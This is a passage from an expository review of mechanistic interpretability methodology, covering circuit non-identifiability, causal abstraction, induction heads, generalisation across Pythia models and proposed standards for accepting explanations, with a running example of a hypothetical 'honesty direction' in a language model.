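A turn of 37 degrees allows a fair amount of learning, so calling that version "random" is a slight overstatement. But if the fully trained features were the model's real ones, we would expect them to have a larger advantage than this.

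They also built artificial activations out of 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and configured the autoencoders with both numbers. Some directions occurred far more often than others, as in real models. All four autoencoder designs reconstructed about 71% of the variation, but three of them found only 7 to 9% of the true directions, nearly all common ones, while the fourth found 43%.

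### Two paths to the same answer

These checks all concern networks or directions with little to explain. The problem is harder when a network has a mechanism and the evidence fits several accounts of it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. Two units, A and B, each copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1.

If we set B to 0, A alone still gives the right output, and vice versa. So there are three perfectly faithful circuits: A, B, and both together. A preference for small circuits rules out the third, which is the correct one, and doesn't help decide between the other two because A and B are interchangeable. An intervention shows which circuit is correct. If we give the network the input 0 but set B to 1, the output becomes 1, whereas the circuit that contains only A predicts 0. The same intervention on A rules out the circuit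 that contains only B.

The backup name movers caused this same redundancy in GPT-2. In the example we know which intervention to try, but in a large network the second path may operate only on some inputs, and nobody has a list of those inputs.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations pass the usual tests in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first network had two inputs and two hidden layers of three units, and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. They searched for explanations in two ways.

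In one approach, Méloux and colleagues started with circuits. They listed every part of the network that computes XOR correctly by itself, and then every way of reading that part's units as logic gates. A single unit can allow several readings. Suppose a unit adds its two inputs, so that its activation is 0, 1, 1 or 2 across the four possible inputs. If we count everything above 0.5 as "true", the unit computes OR. If we count only values above 1.5 as "true", it computes AND. Both readings match the activations, but each leads to a different account of the later units. The search found 85 such circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, which makes 45,543 explanations.

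The other way starts with an algorithm and searches for units that could play the role of its variables. A search using just two algorithms for XOR found 159 matches with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm.

The numbers grew quickly with the width of the hidden layers:

| Units per hidden layer | Median number, circuit first | Median number, algorithm first |
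|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one explanation by the first method, and fewer than 2% had exactly one by the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had fewer spare units.

The totals are less alarming than they look. Many of the 45,543 explanations must differ from one another in only one unit or one threshold. The circuit search also tested only whether a part could do the job alone, so a completeness test like the one for the GPT-2 circuit might reject some of the 85 circuits. And with only four possible inputs, apart from a little noise, a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Méloux and colleagues also tried a larger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. But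 they had made those layers only three units wide so that they could search them.

The result from the second method is harder to dismiss because interchange interventions are the strictest test in common use, and two different algorithms scored perfectly on it in the same network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network contains a single correct explanation. If so, these tests alone can't identify it. That may not matter to someone who only wants to predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists get identical predictions from Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying things.

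### Any algorithm in almost any network

Two algorithms in one network might be bad luck, but the theorem about unrestricted translations in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* makes such matches inevitable. It covers every algorithm for a task and every network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an endless one. This is true of texts and digital images.
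2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. At each layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The second condition is the strictest. The hand-written network for shapes and faces doesn't meet it, because two diamonds and two squares both give H₁ = H₂ = 0. But the condition almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding.

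Roughly, the theorem is true because a complicated enough translation can itself perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network. If the activations identify the input, the translation can recover the input and compute what the algorithm would do with it. If every output is reachable, the translation can also select activations that make the network produce the algorithm's output.

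The theorem shows only that such translations exist, so the researchers tried to learn them, using rotations and then more flexible networks as translators. On the shapes-and-faces task, they had trouble finding the two "same" variables in the last of three layers with rotations. The flexible translators found them almost perfectly in every layer, but also scored more than 80% on networks with random weights, where an intervention that does nothing would score about 50%.

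On the Mary-and-John task, the algorithm's variable recorded whether the names came in the order "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to". Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned this task, but those with 31 and 70 million never did. Flexible translators matched the algorithm to models of all four sizes, and the match was perfect when the weights were random. These networks fail the fifth condition, so the problem also arises in practice where the theorem doesn't apply. For the largest model, rotations came close to a perfect match only after training, and their score rose at roughly the same time as the model learned the task.

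That last result makes rotations seem like the trustworthy choice. The researchers share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Even rotations sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can supply part of the answer. Allowing only rotations would also miss real mechanisms, since some small recurrent networks (which read a sequence one item at a time) store information in ways that no rotation can separate.

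### Control without explanation

Geiger and colleagues connect the theorem to an old dispute in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle had argued that, by a loose enough standard, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation. The usual response was to require that the object's causes and effects match those of the program. The theorem shows that this requirement isn't enough by itself, because the strange translations preserve cause and effect.

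Geiger and colleagues accept this, and even see some use in it. Anyone who has such a translation can set each of the algorithm's variables separately in the network. For example, they can set "the faces match" to false, leave the variable for shapes alone, and get the answer that the algorithm prescribes. Geiger and colleagues don't see what more we could ask for if we only wanted to explain one fixed list of inputs and outputs for one network at one time.

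But people nearly always want to use a small sample of a network's behaviour to predict what it will do elsewhere, after further training, or on a task that nobody has fully defined. A translation tailored to known inputs gives no reason to expect success on new ones, but one that follows how the network stores information might, because the network would encode a new input, such as a pair of arrows, in the same variables.

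The evidence so far is mostly consistent with this. In the paper that proved the theorem, a translator trained on one set of names had low accuracy on another. But Huang and colleagues used common American names to locate a variable, then used that variable to predict a model's errors on the names of Chinese poets. Geiger and colleagues cite this experiment in support, and it does show that a rotation can find a variable that carries over to other names.

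Huang and colleagues' result doesn't show that a false algorithm would have failed, because they didn't test one that a flexible translator had matched to the same model. Geiger and colleagues also stress how hard the strange translations are to learn. They were hard to learn for one algorithm for the shapes-and-faces task, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step. That algorithm never scored much above 50%. Flexible translators succeeded easily for the other two algorithms.

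The new cases also have to be different enough from the original ones for prediction to test an explanation. The flexible translators did well on sentences they hadn't seen, as long as the names were familiar, so the usual test on held-out data would not have revealed that they fail on unfamiliar names. Researchers have to decide in advance which differences an explanation should hold across, because the theory of causal abstraction doesn't specify them.

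The XOR task has only four possible inputs, so there are no new cases on which to test an explanation of the network. Geiger and colleagues could say that nothing is left to explain, or that the rival explanations would make different predictions if somebody trained the network further. The second answer seems better, because an experiment could then decide between the two algorithms.

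## Does a finding about one network hold for others?

Wang and colleagues found their 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small. Even if the circuit had passed every later test, we would only know how one set of 117 million weights completes the sentences about Mary and John. Another language model might complete them differently, and no test on GPT-2 small can rule that out.

Psychologists distinguish idiographic inquiry, which describes an individual case, from nomothetic inquiry, which looks for general laws. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) argues that most people who study mechanisms want general laws but work on single cases, and have no agreed principles for deciding which findings carry over to other models.

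A single network can be worth studying for its own sake if enough people use it. In his 2023 essay, Trott defended research on language models partly because companies were deploying them anyway, and when one failed, someone would have to work out why. But he also took seriously the worry that GPT-4 would make findings about GPT-3 obsolete.

### A sample of one

Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, starting weights and training data, so changing any of the three gives a different instance. A study that finds a circuit in GPT-2 small has therefore sampled only one instance, and it isn't clear from what population. The population might be all transformers, all networks that predict English text, or all networks of GPT-2's size.

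Findings about a few networks are harder to generalise than findings from an ordinary small sample, because researchers cannot draw networks at random from a known source as they can with test photographs. The available networks exist because a company or research group wanted them, and they are not representative of the networks that people could build.

The narrowest useful population consists of networks with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. Researchers call these networks "seeds", after the number that starts the random-number generator. A finding that fails across seeds is unlikely to hold more widely.

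### What would make two mechanisms the same?

Researchers usually identify an attention head by its layer and its number within that layer. The number is arbitrary, because swapping two heads in a layer, along with all their weights, does not change the network's output. A statement such as "Head 2 in layer 3 copies names" therefore cannot be expected to hold for another network, even one that works in exactly the same way.

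Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they match cells in different animals, and they use gene expression, function, timing and connections to do it. Trott proposes five ways in which parts of two networks might correspond:

| Axis | Example of a claim about two networks |
|---|---|
| Function | Both have a head that attends to the previous token |
| Development | Both acquire this head after about 2 billion tokens of training |
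| Position | The head is in layer 3 of both, or halfway up both |
| Relation | In both, a head in a later layer uses what this head writes |
| Configuration | The head's weights lie in a similar region of the space of possible weights |

Trott thinks only function is strictly necessary. The other axes provide further evidence that two parts are alike, and a mismatch on one of them can be informative if it goes with a known difference between the networks, such as size.

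He also considers the objection that automatic methods may soon find each new network's circuits from scratch, making generalisation unnecessary. He replies that researchers would still need a vocabulary for describing how the circuits resembled one another. This gives scientists a good reason to want a theory, but a company that only wants to check its newest model might manage without one.

### Heads that look one token back

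Trott tried out two of the axes, development and position, on a very simple kind of head. He used Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, in nine seeds each. Pythia's developers had saved copies of every model during training, called checkpoints, and he examined 16 of them per network. He ran the networks on ten English stories and measured how much attention each head paid to the token just before the current one:

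R = (A(2,1) + A(3,2) + … + A(n,n−1)) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of tokens in a sentence, and A(i,j) is the share of attention that the head gives to token j when it processes token i. If a head gives the previous token shares of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in a four-token sentence, its score is 0.8. For each network, Trott followed the highest score of any head.

In networks of all four sizes, the score rose sharply around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens. One curve fitted to all 36 networks accounted for 95% of the variation. Over training, the scores of two networks of the same size but different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for networks of different sizes. In larger networks, the score started rising slightly earlier, rose more steeply and peaked higher.

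The correlations are less impressive than they look. Twelve of the 16 checkpoints came from the first 1,000 steps, and any two curves that stay low and then jump at about the same time will correlate strongly. There was also no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, so the timing of the rise could have differed between networks by a few hundred steps without being detected. Still, the rise came in the same short window, in the first 1 or 2% of training, for every seed and size, which is striking.

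The heads' position was much less consistent. In some seeds of the smallest model the strongest heads formed in layer 3, and in others in layer 4. Across sizes, Trott found only a weak tendency for the score to peak in the middle layers. He measured only where the heads attended, so the experiment doesn't show that the networks used these heads for the same purpose.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found the same pattern for heads that help with ambiguous words. The adjective shows whether "lamb" means meat ("marinated lamb") or an animal ("friendly lamb"), so they looked for heads that attend from "lamb" to the adjective. In all nine seeds of the 14-million-parameter model, this attention changed most between training steps 1,000 and 2,000. The strongest head ended up in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

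They also compared functions more carefully by changing the sentences. When they wrote "friendly sort of lamb", one of the small model's two main heads attended mostly to "of", so it had apparently been attending to the previous token in the original sentences too. The 410-million-parameter model had several heads that still attended to the adjective, and some that also worked when the clue was a verb. On the original sentences alone, heads in the two models would have seemed to do the same job, so a judgement that two parts share a function can depend on how many kinds of input researchers have tried.

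### Induction heads

The best candidate for a general finding is the induction head, which Wang and colleagues had found at work in GPT-2's circuit. Its function is easiest to see on a sequence of random words, such as "fox seven green fox". Knowledge of English doesn't help to predict the next word, but a model with an induction head will favour "seven", because "seven" came after "fox" last time. This usually takes two heads:

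1. At "seven", a head in an earlier layer looks one token back and records that "fox" came before.
2. At the second "fox", the induction head looks for a token with the record "fox" and finds "seven".
3. The induction head copies "seven" to the output, which raises its score.

The rule works for any tokens, so the model can repeat sequences that never occurred in training, but it also causes mistakes. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022) ran models on the opening of a Harry Potter book, where "Mrs" is twice followed by "Dursley". Once the models had induction heads, they became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter".

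Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters. Induction heads formed in every ordinary one with more than one layer. This makes sense because the second step needs a record that an earlier layer has written. They tested this explanation by changing the architecture so that a token's key could include part of the previous token's key. With this change, even one-layer transformers showed the improvement in prediction that normally accompanies induction heads.

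In the larger models, the heads appeared after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, close to the figure for Pythia. However, *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that this point depends on the batch size (how much text the model processes per training step) and the length of the texts. With smaller batches, the heads formed after fewer tokens but more steps. All Pythia models used batches of about 2 million tokens, so their similar onset is partly a result of how one group trained them. A law predicting when the heads form would have to include batch size and text length as variables, much as the constant in Kepler's rule turned out to depend on the mass of the sun.

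The internal steps can also differ between networks. Olsson and colleagues found evidence that GPT-2 has a second method. At the second "fox", an earlier head finds the first "fox" and copies its position, 1. The induction head then adds one to this position and attends to token 2, "seven". Some transformers can't use this method because they don't store positions in a suitable way.

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by what it does on repeated random tokens, where it attends to the token that followed the current one last time and raises that token's score. Heads that use the second method meet this definition without a previous-token head, although Trott says that induction heads share their relation to such a head by definition. The induction heads found in so many transformers therefore share a function, which they carry out in at least two ways.

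### How much in-context learning do they explain?

Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This advantage rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats during the short window in which the heads formed. An advantage of 0.4 nats makes the right token about one and a half times as probable. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads removed almost all of the advantage.

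Olsson and colleagues did no such removals in large models, and had only one training run per model, with about 15 checkpoints in each. They relied mainly on the large models' curves looking much the same as the small models'. Some heads in the 13-billion-parameter model also did more than copy. One matched words across English, French and German, and it passed the test on random tokens too. Olsson and colleagues called the case for large models circumstantial and warned against extrapolating over so many orders of magnitude.

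In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function-vector head carries a summary of the task that the examples in a prompt illustrate, such as naming a country's capital. To find these heads, researchers record a head's average activation on prompts with correct examples. They then shuffle the answers so that the examples no longer illustrate the task, insert the recorded average, and measure how much more probable the right answer becomes.

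In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads for induction and the top 2% for function vectors did not overlap. But a head that scored well on one measure tended to score fairly well on the other, so removing one kind could also damage the other mechanism. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and vice versa. They measured accuracy on tasks with ten examples in the prompt, and the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens.

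| Heads removed | Accuracy with ten examples | Advantage at the 500th token |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Above a billion parameters, about the same effect as removing random heads | Larger effect in most models |
| Function-vector heads | Large drop | Smaller effect in most models |

Much of the dispute is therefore about what "in-context learning" means, just as the dispute over image classifiers was about what "relying on texture" means. If the term means learning a task from a few examples, the evidence is against induction heads being the main mechanism in large models. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) had already reported that some heads that matter for such tasks show no induction pattern on random repeated tokens.

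The results also depend on model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind of head had a similar effect on accuracy with ten examples. Someone who studied only that model would have correctly expected induction heads in larger ones, but would have misjudged how much those heads contribute to these tasks.

Induction heads may still matter for learning from examples, however. In the Pythia models, they appeared at around step 1,000, about when accuracy with examples began to rise, whereas function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had earlier behaved like induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads help the more complex function-vector mechanism develop. The removals they carried out can't settle this, but they propose an experiment that might, removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads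 still develop.

### The same algorithm with different heads

Companies often continue to train models after releasing them, so a finding also has to hold after further training of the same network. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked circuits for four simple tasks, including the Mary-and-John task, through 300 billion tokens of training. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

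Name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion training tokens in models of different sizes, but individual heads did not keep this role. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. Other heads compensated for such losses, and the model's performance stayed about the same.

To find out whether the algorithm had also changed, Tigges and colleagues divided it into three steps. For each step, they disrupted the heads named in their account, then every head that could have contributed, and compared the effects. The named heads generally accounted for more than half of the full effect, and for more than 70% in the final step. These figures stayed fairly stable during training and were also high in the larger models.

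The circuits differed somewhat between models. The 160-million-parameter model's circuit had no duplicate-token heads, although the larger models' circuits did. In GPT-2, the negative name movers lowered the score of the right name, while similar heads in Pythia mostly lowered the score of the wrong name, which helped the model choose correctly. Whether these circuits count as one algorithm depends on how much detail we include, as with the variant algorithms for modular addition. Researchers use the method to look for steps they already know about, so they could miss an extra mechanism that contributes less than those steps.

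Tigges and colleagues point out that all their models belong to one family with the same training data, and that harder tasks might allow a greater variety of algorithms. Even for easy tasks, a circuit found with one wording may not work with another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) made 32 variants of four tasks, found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants of the same task. In 86 of the 136 pairs, only one of the two circuits worked on the other variant. Faithfulness scores depend heavily on how researchers calculate them, so some of these failures may come from the measure. But even one network may have more than one circuit for a task, and researchers have to settle this before they look for "the circuit for this task" in a second network.

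### The Newformer

All these comparisons are between transformers. Holtzman and colleagues ask how much of such findings would still apply if transformers went out of use. In their thought experiment, an industrial laboratory releases the Newformer, a language model that doesn't use attention and beats every transformer on most benchmarks. Nobody can afford to train it again, and smaller versions lack its interesting behaviour.

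Statements about attention heads would be useless for studying a new language model that has none. But on the day of its release, people could ask whether it repeats itself more than its training text does, how many examples it needs in a prompt, and whether spelling mistakes make its output worse. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that researchers should put more effort into describing behaviour, which they can test in any model that reads and writes text.

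Before transformers, the leading language models were recurrent networks that used "gates" to control what information they kept. Researchers had learned to visualise the gates, but transformers have none, so the method could not be used on the new models. Researchers still had no good theory of how the recurrent networks worked.

There is also direct evidence that some behavioural rules hold across architectures. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared transformers with Mamba and RWKV, two designs that carry a running summary of the text instead of using standard attention. The comparison covered more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with up to 12 billion parameters. Three simple quantities explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities the models gave to words: how common the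 word is, how often it follows the words just before it, and how close its meaning is to the context. During training, all the models went through the same phases, in which their predictions followed the statistics of longer and longer runs of words.

This supports the argument, but these rules are close to what we would expect from the training task itself. Any system that learns to predict English has to learn which words are common and which follow one another. More specific behavioural rules have not lasted as well when researchers ran the same tests on new models. Image classifiers' preference for texture changed with their training pictures, and many of GPT-3's reasoning biases had disappeared in later models.

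Mechanistic findings vary just as much in how widely they apply. The claim that a particular head moves names can become false when the same network is trained further. The claim that transformers contain induction heads holds for models that differ a thousandfold in size, but it can't apply to a model without attention. A more abstract claim, that the model finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies what came next, could also be true of the Newformer. So how widely a finding applies seems to depend at least as much on how abstractly researchers state it as on whether it concerns behaviour or mechanism.

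The thought experiment makes a more convincing case for starting with the model's behaviour. Holtzman and colleagues note that researchers first saw transformers copying from their input, then found heads that copy, and then found induction heads. People studying the Newformer could likewise begin by giving it "fox seven green fox" and checking whether it outputs "seven". If it did, they would know what to look for inside. They would have to look in the full-sized model, though, because smaller versions might not copy in this way.

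## What standards have been proposed for accepting an explanation?

Since 2020, researchers have proposed several standards for deciding whether an explanation of a network's internals is good enough to accept. It is easiest to compare them by applying each to the same claim, "this direction in the activations is the model's honesty feature."

Imagine the following evidence for the claim. Researchers ask a language model 200 factual questions, with instructions to answer half of them honestly and to lie in answer to the rest. They record the activations a₁ to aₙ of one layer during each answer, and compute a direction v, which has one number for each activation:

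v = (average activations during honest answers) − (average activations during lies).

An answer's score is v₁a₁ + … + vₙaₙ, where a₁, …, aₙ are the model's activations. High scores identify the honest answers with 95% accuracy. Adding a multiple of v to the activations, called steering, also makes the model tell the truth more often, even when it is told to lie.

### Claims that can fail

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) applied this standard to neural networks in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. They argued that researchers relied too much on intuition, and that this had already led to illusory progress in some cases. Their two case studies were saliency maps, which highlight parts of an image, and the study of single neurons. A saliency map can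 suggest a hypothesis, but researchers must still state it and try to refute it. Leavitt and Morcos also showed how to strengthen one hypothesis in steps, from "very weak" to "strong".

The honesty claim could go through similar steps:

- **Very weak:** "The direction v is related to honesty." Hardly any result would contradict this.
- **Stronger:** "Honest answers have higher scores than lies." This can fail, but it doesn't say on which questions.
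- **Strong:** "On medical questions, which we didn't use to find v, honest answers will outscore lies in at least 90% of pairs, whatever their tone. Subtracting v will produce more lies but no more spelling mistakes."

Lee and colleagues add two requirements. A claim should be reproducible, so that the method finds the same mechanism on every run and small changes don't overturn it. It should also be predictive, specifying what will happen under untested conditions. They want to use interpretability to evaluate models, and each requirement supports a different use: repairing a known fault, detecting bad reasoning behind a plausible answer, and anticipating failures.

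They report two successful repairs. The first was to a network that used X-rays of knees to estimate concepts specified by medical experts, then used those estimates to assess arthritis. Its assessments improved considerably when experts corrected the estimates. This isn't an example of post hoc explanation, because the network's designers built the experts' concepts into it. In the second, a system called Sieve improved a language model's programming by altering features for regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text.

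Lee and colleagues also grade four families of methods, none of which meets all three requirements:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Networks built around experts' concepts | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

The grades are hard to interpret because falsifiability is a property of claims, not methods. For example, Wang and colleagues made a claim about attention, that GPT-2's name mover heads attend to the remaining name, and their measurements could have refuted it.

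### Choosing between the survivors

Two incompatible claims can both be falsifiable and survive the tests so far. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) begin *Evaluating Explanations* with such a case, the matrix and coset accounts of how networks combine reorderings. They ask how researchers should have chosen between the two accounts.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi first set four conditions. An explanation has to be about the network itself, refer to things that really exist inside it, make testable predictions and give a step-by-step chain of causes (the "causal-mechanistic" condition). They then compare the explanations that qualify by their "explanatory virtues", a list drawn from Bayesian statistics, the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, the physicist David Deutsch and the covering-law account of Hempel and Oppenheim. They consider three virtues the most important: simplicity, fruitfulness (success on observations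 made after the explanation was proposed) and being hard to vary.

Deutsch explains the last of these with the seasons. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad while her daughter visits Hades. The myth is falsifiable, since it implies that winter comes everywhere at once, but we could replace Demeter with another goddess and predict exactly the same. The tilt of the Earth's axis also explains the seasons, and we can't change any part of that explanation without changing what it predicts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation E hard to vary if no small edit increases

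log P(x | E) − k(E),

where P(x | E) is the probability that E gives to the observations x, and k(E) is the complexity of E.

The honesty claim resembles the myth in this respect. If "honesty" can be replaced with "sincerity" or "confidence" without changing any prediction, the word adds nothing to the explanation. The claim also does not meet the causal-mechanistic condition, because it doesn't identify which parts of the model produce v or which use it. Under the rubric, it could earn partial credit as part of a fuller explanation.

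Unification is the virtue of connecting observations that would otherwise be separate. For observations x₁ to xₙ that somebody has already made, the corresponding quantity is called co-explanation:

log [P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E))].

Suppose an account implies that v has a 50% chance of detecting lies about medicine and a 50% chance of detecting lies about money, but that it will detect either both or neither. The probability of both successes is then 1/2, whereas it would be 1/4 if they were independent. If both occur, the co-explanation is log₂(1/2 ÷ 1/4) = log₂ 2, or one bit.

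Simplicity is harder to define. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss three measures: the number of things an explanation mentions, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that could produce it. These measures can give different results for v. In a layer with 4,096 units, a single neuron and a single direction each count as one thing, but identifying the neuron takes 12 bits, while writing out the direction at 16 bits per number takes 65,536 bits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the choice of measure as an open problem.

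They also graded four methods by how much each rewards the virtues. For causal steps, circuits and compact proofs (which turn an explanation into a guaranteed minimum accuracy) got full marks, sparse autoencoders got half marks, and clustering, which describes groups of similar activations, got none. Only compact proofs got even half marks for general laws. Circuit research did poorly on unification because researchers usually study one circuit at a time and don't credit it for sharing parts with others. All four methods got full marks for falsifiability, whereas Lee and colleagues gave sparse autoencoders only a "maybe".

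An explanation can be falsifiable and still fail other criteria in the rubric. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the rubric to the complete record of a network's arithmetic, which is accurate, precise, consistent and falsifiable, but fails on simplicity, unification and fruitfulness.

It is less clear that explanatory virtues such as simplicity are signs of truth, as some claim. Van Fraassen would say that simplicity is a reason to use an explanation but not to believe it. If Lillicrap and Kording are right that a network trained on a complex task contains a long tail of small rules, a short account of the network will usually leave some of them out.

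### Naming what the evidence can't tell apart

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, worry less about which explanation is best than about whether the evidence answers the question at all. They want researchers to specify three things:

1. the estimand, which is the exact quantity that would answer the question
2. the intervention class, which is the set of changes to the network that the question involves
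3. the equivalence class, which is the set of explanations that the available evidence can't tell apart.

For the 95% accuracy figure, the estimand is how well the score separates honest answers from lies on questions like these 200. Nobody changed any activations to measure it. The equivalence class contains every property that went along with honesty in the experiment. One is the instruction itself, since v may simply record whether the prompt asked for a lie. Joshi and colleagues suggest another, formality. Suppose the answers were distributed like this:

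| | Formal | Casual |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 95 | 5 |
| Lie | 5 | 95 |

A direction that responds only to formality would identify honest answers with 95% accuracy, the same as v. If researchers collect a new set with 50 answers for each combination of honesty and formality, the formality direction's accuracy falls to 50%, while a real honesty direction should still do well. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the label "honesty" describes a direction together with the examples used to test it, and that researchers should report both.

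The steering experiment instead measures how the model's answers change when researchers add αv to its activations, for various strengths α. It shows that v can be used to control truthfulness on the prompts tested. To claim that the model represents honesty along v, researchers would also have to show that the effect carries over to other kinds of prompt, that adding v doesn't alter unrelated behaviour, and ideally that v combines with the rest of the computation as a variable for honesty should.

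The framework is based on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. The lowest rung is association (do high scores go with honest answers?), the next is intervention (does adding v make answers more honest on average?), and the top is the counterfactual (would this particular lie have been a true answer if v had been higher?). Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one.

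The top rung seems easier to reach for networks than in medicine, since researchers can repeat a run exactly with one activation changed. Joshi and colleagues object that this leaves open what should stay fixed, because changing one activation also changes how later layers process the others. The objection is fair, given how the backup name movers behave, but in a network researchers can at least list everything they allowed to change.

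In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers on the insides of models with the evidence for those claims. Claude Opus 4.5 did most of the main classification, under human supervision. For about 54% of the claims, the wording could suggest a stronger causal claim than the method supports. When seven language models repeated the exercise with fixed instructions, the figure ranged from 34% to 66%. Joshi and colleagues stress that the result concerns wording, not whether the findings are true. They classify "encodes" as a counterfactual claim in the pilot study but as a claim of association in their checklist for researchers, so "v encodes honesty" could pass or fail depending on which list the reviewer uses.

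### From a direction to a mechanism

A precise statement about v still isn't an account of how the model produces honest answers. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, set out five principles for getting from one to the other, largely based on the history of neuroscience, together with a caveat about measurement that applies to all five. Here they are with the tests that they suggest for v:

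| Principle | Question about v | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Caveat: results depend on measurement | Did the method create the effect? | Find v again with other prompts, and compare it with directions from networks with random weights |
| 1. The object of explanation is a hypothesis | Is one direction the right thing to study? | Remove v and check whether a probe can still detect lies |
| 2. Represented information may go unused | Does the model use v? | Change only v and measure later layers |
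| 3. Causal relevance isn't a causal role | What does v contribute? | Find inputs for which rival roles predict different results |
| 4. Separate roles aren't an organisation | What produces v, and what uses it? | Block the paths into and out of v, one at a time |
| 5. Look for what stays the same | Does the account hold for other topics, seeds and models? | Repeat the tests, and return to the first principle if v fails |

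Songbirds illustrate the third principle. Suddenly silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its singing at once, yet the bird recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also disturbs downstream regions, so its effect doesn't reveal what the silenced region does. Ablating v could mislead researchers in the same way.

For the fourth principle, Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. An area on each side of the brain holds a plan for the movement during the delay. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the delay ended. Each side can apparently keep the plan and restore it to the other. Silencing only one side would not have revealed this. A model might likewise keep the same information about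 honesty in two places.

The third principle also requires a definition of honesty. As Williams and colleagues explain, philosophers usually define lying as asserting something one doesn't believe, and deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief. A mistake is therefore false but not a lie, a character's words in a novel may be neither, and a true answer can deceive by leaving something out. These cases help distinguish several things v might track. If v tracks truth, its score should drop when the model makes a mistake, but if it tracks lying, the score should drop only when the model contradicts what it believes.

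Many philosophers doubt that models have beliefs. Williams and colleagues cite Herrmann and Levinstein, who propose four criteria for treating an internal state as a belief and say that a state can satisfy them to different degrees. The answer to "is v the honesty feature?" may therefore be "partly", which a pass-or-fail test doesn't allow.

Hu and colleagues do not say how much evidence is enough at any step, and a single study may address only some of the steps. The principles are therefore more useful for choosing the next experiment than for deciding when to stop.

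### Can one explanation meet them all?

The standards conflict most directly when a simpler account fits less well. Suppose researchers collect 200 new answers, about half of them with high scores. The plain account, "v tracks honesty", predicts correctly whether the score is high or low for 85% of them. A longer account, "v tracks honesty, except in fiction and when the user is upset", is right for 95%. If each account is equally reliable for high and low scores, the plain one leaves about 122 bits unexplained and the longer one about 57, so the exceptions save 65 bits. Whether they are worth adding depends on what they cost to write down and on how much data there is:

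| Cost of the exceptions | 200 answers | 2,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Longer account | Longer account |
| 100 bits | Plain account | Longer account |

The better explanation under the formula for being hard to vary can therefore change just because somebody collects more answers of the same kind. A researcher could avoid this, following Joshi and colleagues, by keeping the plain account and stating that it doesn't apply to fiction or upset users. But that makes the claim narrower, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi value explanations that connect many different observations. Joshi and colleagues, however, prefer a narrow claim with clear limits to a broad one that goes beyond its evidence.

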